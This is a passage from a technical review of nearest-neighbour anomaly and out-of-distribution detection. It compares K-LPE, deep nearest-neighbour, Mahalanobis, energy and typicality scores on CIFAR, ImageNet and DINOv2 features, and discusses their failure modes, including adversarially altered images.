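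Root and colleagues estimate that the test sets measure performance to within 2% to 5%, reasoning that each contains at least 500 anomalies. This seems too optimistic for SMTP, the dataset of network connections that shows the largest gap. The widely used version of SMTP has the same number of records, 95,156, but only 30 attacks. If they used that version, ranking four or five attacks differently could account for the whole gap of 0.149.

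The details of a nearest-neighbour score also matter about as much as the choice between nearest neighbours and an SVM. On Annthyroid, the bipartite score and averaged K-LPE differ by 0.070, although both rank inputs by distances to their neighbours. Averaged K-LPE and the SVM differ by 0.072.

The choice of SVM parameters is a more serious weakness in the comparison. Root and colleagues copied them from an earlier paper on another anomaly detector, but chose RankAD's separately for each data set by cross-validation on nominal points. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well an SVM would do with a bandwidth chosen just as carefully. They attribute the SVM's poor results to its fitting a single level set, but a badly chosen bandwidth would explain those results equally well.

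The SVM scored the test points between 3 times (Satellite) and 29 times (HTTP) as fast as averaged K-LPE. RankAD took about as long as the SVM on most data sets. The SVM's speed suggests that it had few support vectors and therefore a small ν, the setting that preserves the fewest level sets. Differences between the programs could also explain part of the speed.

All of these comparisons come from researchers proposing a nearest-neighbour method or, in RankAD's case, a detector trained on nearest-neighbour scores, so they had more reason to tune their own detector than the SVM. The results make averaged K-LPE a reasonable first choice for data of this kind, but the gaps depend too much on settings to show that it is better in general.

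A user with enough nominal data can run a fairer test by giving both detectors the same training points and calibration set. Before looking at any anomalies, the user can fix K by a rule such as n^(2/5), set ν to about 0.5 and choose c by held-out likelihood. The user can then treat one known kind of nominal input as anomalous, as suggested earlier for choosing K, and measure each detector's power at the false-alarm rate they need.

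## Scoring inputs by a trained classifier's features

All the detectors described so far need a distance between inputs, and the obvious distances work badly for photographs and text. Take a 32 × 32 black-and-white pattern of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the shifted copy is at a Euclidean distance of √1,024, or 32, from the original, the largest possible. A blank grey image differs from the pattern by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its distance is 16. With the striped pattern as the reference, the blank image would therefore get a lower nearest-neighbour anomaly score than the shifted stripes. Changes in brightness cause a similar problem. In a 32 × 32 colour image, adding 0.2 to every value moves the image by 11.1, while turning a black object of 6 × 6 pixels white moves it by only 10.4.

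Text has no natural coordinates. Word counts can supply them, but they put "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" at the same point and show no overlap between "doctors treat kids" and "physicians help children".

A trained network's features give a better measure of distance between inputs. The network passes an input through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes at a chosen layer form the input's feature vector. Most detectors use the penultimate layer, just before the final layer, which computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The penultimate layer has 512 features in ResNet-18, a small image network, and 2,048 in the larger ResNet-50. The final layer only takes weighted sums of these features, so training has to give images of the same class similar features despite differences in position and lighting.

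### What the minimum-volume set means in feature space

The feature vector of an input x is φ(x). K-LPE works as before with φ(x) in place of x, so the density is that of the features, and the minimum-volume set is a region of feature space. The p-value of a test input η is the probability that a nominal input's features fall where the density is no higher than at φ(η).

With feature-based scores, the optimality theorem still requires an assumption about the anomalies, in this case that their features are spread uniformly. There is no particular reason to believe this. The choice of coordinates determines which inputs a density rule flags, and here the coordinates are features learned by training the network for a different task.

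A network also discards information. Suppose inputs have two independent coordinates, u and v, each with a standard normal distribution, and the class depends only on the sign of u. A network trained on the classes may keep u and drop v. An input with u = 0 and v = 100 would then have a p-value of practically zero in the original space but a p-value of 1 in feature space, because u = 0 is the most typical value. More reference points would not change this, because the features don't include v.

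*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) studies a realistic version of this problem, in which a classifier's features lose information about an image's domain, the general kind of picture it is. In its experiments, adding a domain filter to a nearest-neighbour score cut the FPR95 on out-of-domain images from 25.4% to 3.2%, so the images held information that the score had missed when it used only the classifier's features.

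### The deep nearest-neighbour procedure

The best-known version of the method comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It takes an already trained classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the penultimate feature vector φ(x_i) of every training image.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that z_i = φ(x_i)/‖φ(x_i)‖.
3. Compute the feature vector of the new image and scale it in the same way to get z.
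4. Find R(z), the Euclidean distance from z to the K-th nearest of the training vectors.
5. Flag the image if R(z) exceeds a threshold t, chosen so that 95% of nominal images pass.

This is the K-LPE decision rule at α = 0.05, since K-LPE also amounts to a fixed cut-off on the distance. The user can set t from a separate calibration set, as before.

The calibration images must be ones that the network was not trained on. Training draws the features of the training images together, so a new nominal image tends to lie farther from them than they lie from each other. Ranking its distance among the training images' distances, as the 2009 procedure does, would therefore produce more than 5% false alarms. The leave-one-out guarantee fails for the same reason, unless the network was not trained on any of the images in the reference set.

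Sun and colleagues do not cite Zhao and Saligrama. They describe their paper as the first to demonstrate the use of nearest-neighbour distance for out-of-distribution detection. They distinguish this task from anomaly detection because the system must also sort nominal inputs into several classes. Their claim is defensible only for this narrower task, since their reference list includes *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020).

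Another forerunner, Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018), looks up an input's neighbours at several layers and checks whether their labels agree with the network's prediction. PatchCore, a forerunner from industrial inspection, stores features of small patches from pictures of flawless products and flags a product if any of its patches is far from every stored patch.

Sun and colleagues also prove an optimality theorem. They assume that out-of-distribution features have a constant density wherever the nominal density is below some level, and never occur elsewhere. A threshold on R(z) then gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is nominal. Because they choose the level to fit the threshold, the result is an algebraic identity between two estimates and does not establish that either is accurate.

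The accuracy guarantee relies on a convergence rate that contains the term (K/n)^(1/(m − 1)), where m is the number of features. With the ImageNet settings of K = 1,000, n = 1.28 million and m = 2,048, this term is 0.997, so the rate provides almost no guarantee at this sample size. The features may have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which would speed up convergence, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

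### Softmax confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest alternative is softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. The softmax function turns the logits l_1, …, l_C into probabilities, exp(l_c)/Σ exp(l_j), and the score is the largest of them. It requires almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes these probabilities. But the score depends only on the differences between the logits, which is why the network in the earlier example could classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

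The energy score, from Liu and colleagues in 2020, also uses the overall level of the logits. It is −log Σ exp(l_j), and a higher value indicates a more anomalous input. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 10 and 0 for one image, and 2 and −8 for another. The softmax confidence is 0.99995 for both. The energies are −10 and −2, so the energy score rates the second image as more anomalous.

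The Mahalanobis score uses the features instead of the logits. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the standard form, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018. The user computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S shared by all classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

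The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together. The difference estimates a likelihood ratio. In the general p-value, the variant replaces the uniform density f1 with a broad Gaussian around the training data.

Sun and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption and report that a statistical test rejects it for every class. With thousands of images per class, however, such a test rejects the assumption even when the departures from a Gaussian are harmless, so detection results are better evidence.

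### The 2022 experiments on CIFAR and ImageNet

Sun and colleagues ran their smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18, set K = 50, and tested it on five collections of other images, including house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, they used a ResNet-50, K = 1,000 and four test collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

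One version of each network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and another with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The table gives averages over the test collections. FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Score | Training loss | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
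|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | cross-entropy | 57.7% | 0.909 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Energy | cross-entropy | 38.0% | 0.931 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis | cross-entropy | 37.9% | 0.865 | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| Nearest neighbours | cross-entropy | 29.2% | 0.946 | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| Mahalanobis (SSD+) | contrastive | 16.5% | 0.972 | 63.2% | 0.801 |
| Nearest neighbours | contrastive | 11.1% | 0.979 | 38.5% | 0.909 |

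With cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had the lowest average FPR95 but were not the best score on any of the five collections. The Mahalanobis score missed fewer images on three of them, including house numbers, where it missed 9.2% compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours. Energy missed fewer on the other two. Nearest neighbours were more consistent, with a worst result of 47.8%, compared with 55.2% for energy and 83.5% for Mahalanobis.

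On ImageNet, the lead of nearest neighbours over energy comes entirely from the textures collection, where nearest neighbours missed 10.9% of images and energy missed 53.7%. Energy missed fewer images in each of the other three collections, averaging 60.0% against 68.9% for nearest neighbours. Energy also had a higher overall AUROC.

Sun and colleagues report that their method beats the best baseline on ImageNet by 18 percentage points. That baseline, a modified softmax score called ODIN, used the cross-entropy network, while their method used the contrastive one. On the cross-entropy network, nearest neighbours beat ODIN by only 1.8 points, so the other 16.2 come from the change in training.

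The comparison with SSD+ is fairer because both scores use the same contrastive network. The miss rate for nearest neighbours was 24.8 percentage points lower on ImageNet and 5.4 points lower on CIFAR-10. On the harder test of telling CIFAR-10 images from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, nearest neighbours missed 38.8% and SSD+ missed 45.5%. The advantage over Mahalanobis also holds for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. With a transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the average miss rates were 38.0% for nearest neighbours and 63.2% for Mahalanobis.

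A one-class SVM did badly on the CIFAR-10 contrastive features, with an FPR95 of 52.3% and an AUROC of 0.652, but its bandwidth was probably too large. The kernel was exp(−‖x − y‖²/512). If the SVM used unit-length vectors, as the nearest-neighbour score did, the squared distance between any two is at most 4, so the kernel value is always at least 0.992. The fitted function then depends almost entirely on the distance to one weighted average of the training features, and a single average cannot describe ten separate classes.

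### Scaling features to unit length

Scaling the vectors mattered more than any other choice Sun and colleagues tested. On ImageNet with contrastive training, scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 points, so the unscaled distance must have missed about 99.5% of out-of-distribution images. A random score would miss 95%.

The reason is that the distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as on the angle θ between them:

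‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

In these networks, nominal images had longer feature vectors than out-of-distribution ones. For example, a nominal vector of length 10 at an angle of 55° to a training vector of the same length is 9.2 away from it. An out-of-distribution vector of length 5 at 60° to that training vector is only 8.7 away. After scaling every vector to length 1, the distances are 0.92 and 1.00, so the out-of-distribution image is farther away. As with cosine distance, the detector then misses any anomaly that affects only the length.

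Müller and Hein found that feature-vector length also interferes with the Mahalanobis score. In the transformer SwinV2-B, lengths vary far more than a Gaussian model allows, and images with longer vectors received higher anomaly scores whether or not they were nominal. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes. It missed 31.3% when used with another transformer that had lower classification accuracy but more regular lengths. Plain black or single-colour images often escaped detection because they produce short vectors.

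Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales the vectors to unit length before computing the means and the covariance. They report that, in tests on 44 ImageNet networks, it consistently improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis score and outperformed detectors based on cosine distance, among which they include the method of Sun and colleagues.

In the 2022 results, the nearest-neighbour score's lead over the plain Mahalanobis score may have come partly from scaling the features instead of from using neighbours. Scaling cannot explain its lead over SSD+, which also scales its features. Müller and Hein also dispute that out-of-distribution images generally have shorter feature vectors, so the error caused by not scaling may go in different directions in different networks.

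### Training, choice of layer and averaging

Contrastive training reduced the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour scores from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. When each class occupies a smaller part of feature space, the region that holds 95% of nominal inputs is smaller too, and scattered anomalies are less likely to fall inside it. On ImageNet, however, the FPR95 for textures rose from 10.9% to 15.6%. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the other network, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

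The contrastive loss acts on a further layer of 128 numbers, called the projection head. Sun and colleagues found that distances in this layer are worse for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than distances in the penultimate layer, probably because the smaller layer retains less information. Replacing the K-th neighbour distance with the average distance to the K nearest neighbours made little difference. Capping unusually large features, a technique called activation rectification, lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%.

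### The number of neighbours and the size of the reference set

Sun and colleagues chose K from ten values between 1 and 5,000 using a separate validation procedure. The table compares their choices with Zhao and Saligrama's rule of thumb.

| Reference set | Images | Average per class | K used | n^(2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 200 | 76 |
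| ImageNet | 1,280,000 | 1,280 | 1,000 | 277 |
| 1% of ImageNet | 12,800 | 13 | 10 | 44 |

The rule comes within a factor of five each time, but it does not explain why two reference sets of the same size need values as different as 50 and 200. On ImageNet, the best K was proportional to the number of images, so the ball around an input contained the same 0.08% of the reference set in both cases. K was also close to the number of images in a class, so the K-th neighbour of a typical image is near the far side of its class, and the score behaves more like a distance to the whole class than a measure of local density.

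Using a random 1% of the ImageNet features barely affected detection, raising the FPR95 from 38.5% to 39.2%, but it cuts storage from 10.5 GB to 105 MB. The full set has 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, at 4 bytes per number. The Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take up about 25 MB.

An exact search of the full set takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image. Sun and colleagues measured 10.5 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation, compared with 7.0 for both a search of the 1% sample and softmax confidence. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists nearest neighbours among the methods that can slow a network down by orders of magnitude. Its timings used batches of 200 images. The search software and the batch size could both affect the comparison, so users should time the detector on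 their own equipment. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also point out that a stored set of training features can expose private training data to attack.

Carefully selected points may work better than a random sample. *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models* (2023) notes that smaller random samples reduce performance, and proposes searching among selected representative points instead.

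### Results on a common benchmark

Comparisons across papers are unreliable because researchers choose different test images. OpenOOD addresses this by running about 40 methods on the same data. Zhang and colleagues divide the out-of-distribution collections into near ones, which are hard to detect, and far ones, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near collections contain similar kinds of objects, and the far ones contain digits, textures and scenes. The table gives AUROC values for networks trained with cross-entropy. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

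| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
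| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

Nearest-neighbour scores outperformed softmax confidence and energy on every far group. On the CIFAR-100 far group, their AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.778 for softmax confidence and 0.798 for energy. They did worse than both on the near groups of the two ImageNet benchmarks. One plausible explanation is that an unfamiliar animal has features close to those of similar animals in the training set, so its neighbour distance is ordinary. The classifier may still divide its probability among several classes, which lowers its softmax confidence.

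The relative Mahalanobis score shows how much the assumed distribution of anomalies can matter. Subtracting the distance to the overall Gaussian raised the AUROC on ImageNet's near group from 0.554 to 0.770 with the same features. This made the relative score the best of these five on the near group, but ASH, which removes part of the network's activations before scoring, reached 0.782 there and 0.957 on the far group.

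For the ImageNet part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues sorted the image collections into near and far groups by how well detectors performed on them, so the finding that near images are harder partly follows from the grouping. They also tuned settings such as K on a separate sample of out-of-distribution images, so a user without such images may choose a worse K.

A further test added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the nominal classes to the nominal test images. On the near group of ImageNet, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, and the detectors tended to flag a blurred dog as well as unknown objects. If blurred photographs are acceptable in use, the calibration set must contain them for the false-alarm rate to be right. Including them raises the threshold, which lets more unknown objects through.

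Nearest-neighbour scores remain a standard baseline. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) includes them in its OpenOOD comparison of both older image networks and transformers. Outside the usual benchmarks, *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) reports that nearest-neighbour scores beat softmax confidence by a large margin on aerial and satellite scenes.

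### Features from large pretrained networks

A user can take the features from a network that someone else trained on a much larger collection. DINOv2 is such a network, trained on images without labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the nearest-neighbour score to its features with ImageNet as the nominal data. They used the same four sources of out-of-distribution images as the 2022 experiments. The average FPR95 was 28.3%, compared with 48.1% for softmax confidence and 52.3% for energy on DINOv2. The corresponding AUROC values were 0.922, 0.873 and 0.821. (Elsewhere the paper gives the nearest-neighbour baseline as 29.3%, without explaining the difference.)

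Set beside the earlier results, these figures suggest that better features have helped more than better scores:

| Network | Average FPR95 of nearest neighbours, ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 38.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 38.0% |
| DINOv2 | 28.3% |
| DINOv2 with specialised final layers | 17.0% |

The figures come from two papers, which may have used different values of K and different samples from the four sources, so small gaps mean little. Zhao and colleagues produced the last row by dividing the ImageNet classes into groups and training a separate copy of the network's final block for each group. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four collections. This fits the concern about discarded information, since fine-tuning trains the network only to separate the known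 classes.

Detection with DINOv2 still depends heavily on the type of image. The score missed 5.7% of the iNaturalist images but 43.3% of the Places scenes. Zhao and colleagues also report an average FPR95 of only 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, another collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes. This result is surprising and needs independent confirmation, because they chose these two collections as harder tests, and nearest neighbours did poorly with a ResNet-50 on the near group, which includes NINCO.

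DINOv2's training data may well have included many of the kinds of image that the tests treat as unfamiliar. This does not invalidate the tests, because the reference set, not the training data, determines what counts as nominal. But it makes them weak evidence about performance on images unlike any in the training data.

There is less evidence for language models. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) applies the idea to models that look for security flaws in program code. An encoder turns the code into feature vectors, and the study measures the cosine distance from each test sample to its nearest training samples. It then sorts the test samples into ten equal groups by distance and measures the error rate in each group, both for the encoder's own predictions and for those of a separate language model. The language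 model's softmax confidence serves as a baseline.

The second use differs from the image experiments because the features come from one model and the errors from another. A long distance means that the code is unlike the encoder's training samples, but the language model may have trained on similar code. A general-purpose language model's training text covers a vast range of subjects, so the user has to decide which texts count as nominal before a distance to them is meaningful.

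## Inputs the detector misses

Most of the misses described here occur because the input's exact p-value is above α, so a larger reference set would not prevent them.

### Anomalies in dense regions

In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, nominal points lie about 10 from the origin and about 14 from one another. With 1,000 reference points and K = 10, a typical nominal point is about 12.1 from its tenth-nearest reference point, but the origin is only 8.4 from its own. The origin therefore gets a score of 1, the most typical score possible, even though the probability that a nominal input lands within 5 of it is below 10⁻¹³.

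A score of 1 is correct for a minimum-volume set. At α = 0.05, this set is a ball of radius 11.2 around the origin. Removing a ball of radius 5 from its centre would reduce its volume by about one part in 10³⁵, so practically no uniformly spread anomaly would land in the removed region. Missing inputs near the centre matters only when something produces them, such as a fault that makes every sensor report its average value.

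Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose to test whether inputs have a typical density instead of a high one. A batch of M inputs passes if

|−(1/M) Σ log f(x_m) − H| ≤ ε,

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log f over the nominal distribution. For a single input from the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the test accepts a shell between radii of about 8.5 and 11.3 at α = 0.05, so it flags the origin. The shell has more than three times the volume of the minimum-volume ball, however, so the test misses more than three times as many uniformly spread anomalies.

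The proposal responded to a puzzling result. Several generative models, which are networks that learn the distribution of their training images, were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs but gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues tested batches of images with Glow, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution batches that the typicality test flagged in some of the Glow and PixelCNN tests, at false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%.

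| Model and nominal images | Out-of-distribution images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test works well in some cases, but mostly on batches, whereas a detector usually has to judge one input at a time. It also fails when two kinds of image have similar densities, as in the last row. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes. Their theory also predicts failure in the opposite case, where the typical out-of-distribution inputs fall inside the nominal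 typical set.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that typicality explains the puzzle. They think it more likely that the models estimate the density badly where they have no data. In their example, the nominal distribution has a million equally likely outcomes, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 impossible ones. Each impossible outcome then has a slightly higher probability than each real one, yet the model's average log-probability on real data falls by only 0.01, so standard measures of fit would hardly reveal the error. K-LPE avoids this problem because an input far from all reference points always has a large neighbour distance.

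They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For example, if each coordinate of an input is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, the typical set contains inputs with about 75% ones. It excludes the all-ones input, even though that input is the most probable. Replacing one of the typical inputs with the all-ones input gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. Le Lan and Dinh show that the choice of coordinates affects typicality as well as density.

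Neither approach detects anomalies whose densities have the same distribution as those of nominal inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath take points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and move each one onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. This leaves the distribution of densities unchanged, so a density rule and a typicality test at α = 0.05 each flag only 5% of the moved points, although a user who knew about the line could catch them all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that, under mild conditions, every test based on a single number computed from an input misses some anomalies in this way.

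The evidence on whether typicality helps varies with the data. *LACToS* (2026) cites earlier work in which typicality detected out-of-distribution images better than density did, especially in high dimensions. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the typicality test did worse than density on tabular data on every overall measure. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) adds that the test loses power when batches are small.

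In testing, anomalies in dense regions produce an AUROC below 0.5 or p-values that cluster near 1. A simple remedy for K-LPE is to flag inputs with unusually short neighbour distances as well as unusually long ones, with a false-alarm rate of α/2 on each side. This lowers power against remote anomalies. If the anomalies in the 100-dimensional example have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, then with exact densities and α = 0.05, the one-sided rule detects 40% of them and the two-sided rule detects 30%.

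### Differences that the features do not record

If two inputs have the same feature vector, every feature-based detector must treat them alike. Li and colleagues build on this fact to argue more broadly that these detectors determine whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

Their simplest experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. With dogs as the out-of-distribution class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A nearest-neighbour score on these features would probably do little better, since each dog's features would be close to those of some cats.

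Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples to separate the features of nominal images from those of out-of-distribution images. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects from other classes. With DINOv2 features, its AUROC was below 0.95.

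The oracle's error is good evidence that nominal and out-of-distribution features overlap, but their claim that it is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong, because the oracle can draw only flat boundaries. If nominal features formed a ring around a cluster of out-of-distribution ones, no flat boundary would separate the two groups, but a nearest-neighbour distance could.

A second experiment shows that a detector can fail even when the features contain the information it needs. Li and colleagues used out-of-distribution examples to choose the most useful directions in feature space and computed the Mahalanobis score from those alone. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A user who doesn't know what the anomalies will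 look like therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in a different kind of detector, which measures how a network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 test settings, a linear classifier with access to labels separated nominal from out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to nominal data came close.

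These results show that a detector built only from nominal data cannot guarantee good performance. Such detectors can still be useful because many anomalies differ from nominal inputs in the features a network records, so the practical question is which network to use.

*Domain Feature Collapse* addresses this for training sets in which every image is of one general kind, such as satellite photographs. It proves that a network that keeps only the information it needs for its classes will discard whatever identifies the general kind, provided the two are independent. Real networks compress their inputs less thoroughly, so the theorem describes a tendency. The study compared nearest-neighbour scores on the features of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the nominal classes with scores on DINOv2 features without fine-tuning. It also combined them, using DINOv2 as a filter before the ResNet-50 score. The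 table gives the average FPR95 over ten training sets:

| Features | Unseen classes of the same general kind | Images of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The filter does not help detect inputs from unseen classes of the same kind, and almost two thirds of these inputs still go undetected. It also adds false alarms. A user who wants an overall false-alarm rate of α = 0.05 can allow 0.01 for the filter and 0.04 for the second detector, since the combined rate can't exceed their sum.

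On an eleventh training set, photographs of rocks, the filter still missed 52.5% of images of other kinds. The training images included outliers such as a marble countertop, which raised the threshold because it was set so that 99% of training images passed. Lowering that share to 98% reduced the misses to 27.9%.

Training on example anomalies helps only if they resemble the anomalies that occur later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "other" class. The network classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, training a network to be uncertain about outliers improved detection of most unseen classes but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

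### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A user often wants to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which is a different question from whether the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel separated the two problems in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), the preprint that introduced softmax confidence.

The detector can accept inputs that the classifier often gets wrong and flag inputs that it almost always gets right. Suppose that two equally common classes have one-dimensional Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. The overall density is highest at 0, so an input there has a p-value of 1, but even the best possible classifier is right only half the time. An input at 4 has a p-value of 0.001, so the detector flags it, yet the same classifier has a 99.97% chance of classifying it correctly.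 K-LPE ignores the class labels, so its score contains no information about where the classes overlap.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a good novelty detector rejects unfamiliar inputs that the classifier would have handled correctly and accepts ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier is certain to be wrong only on inputs from entirely new classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is given an ape of an unfamiliar breed, for which "ape" is still the right answer.

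Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs. Of these, 900 are nominal, and it gets 5% of them, or 45, wrong. Another 60 belong to new classes, so it gets all of them wrong. The last 40 are unusual examples of known classes, and it gets 8 of them wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag the 100 inputs in the last two groups. It would catch 68 of the classifier's 113 errors, but it would miss the 45 errors on nominal inputs and reject 32 correct answers.

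In published measurements, scores for one task also transfer poorly to the other. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) finds that out-of-distribution detectors are not well suited to predicting a classifier's errors. In the other direction, Li and colleagues tested whether scores based on the classifier's uncertainty could separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, which are nominal but ambiguous. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because the classifier was uncertain about both.

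They report a similar failure for text. BART, a language model, was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and reached 96.3% accuracy. At a 5% false-alarm rate, uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of these pairs correctly. Whether such misses matter depends on the detector's purpose.

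A user who wants to detect both novel inputs and classification errors needs two scores, such as the nearest-neighbour distance for novelty and softmax confidence for errors. The user can set the novelty threshold with nominal inputs alone, but needs inputs with known correct labels to choose a confidence threshold that limits the error rate.

### Inputs built by an adversary

Some anomalies are inputs that someone has altered, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes those meant to mislead the classifier from those meant to mislead the detector.

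Detectors offer little protection against alterations aimed at the classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) altered CIFAR images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range to make a classifier fail, and found that detectors flagged few of the altered images. The paper argues that these should count as nominal because they are almost identical to nominal photographs. On this view, accepting them is not a miss, but the user still needs a separate defence for the classifier.

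In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) found that small changes to an image, designed to fool the detector, could easily make strong detectors accept an out-of-distribution image or flag a nominal one. These detectors included softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance. The relative Mahalanobis score and ensembles of detectors lost less performance than the others.

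These results probably extend to nearest-neighbour scores, because the weakness comes mainly from the network. Suppose a change of size δ in the input moves the feature vector by at most Lδ. By the triangle inequality, the distance to every reference point changes by at most Lδ, and so does the K-th neighbour distance. An input whose distance exceeds the threshold by a margin m therefore stays flagged under any change smaller than m/L. On raw inputs L is 1, so a margin of 0.2 protects against changes smaller than 0.2. For a network with L = 100, the same margin protects only against changes smaller than 0.002.

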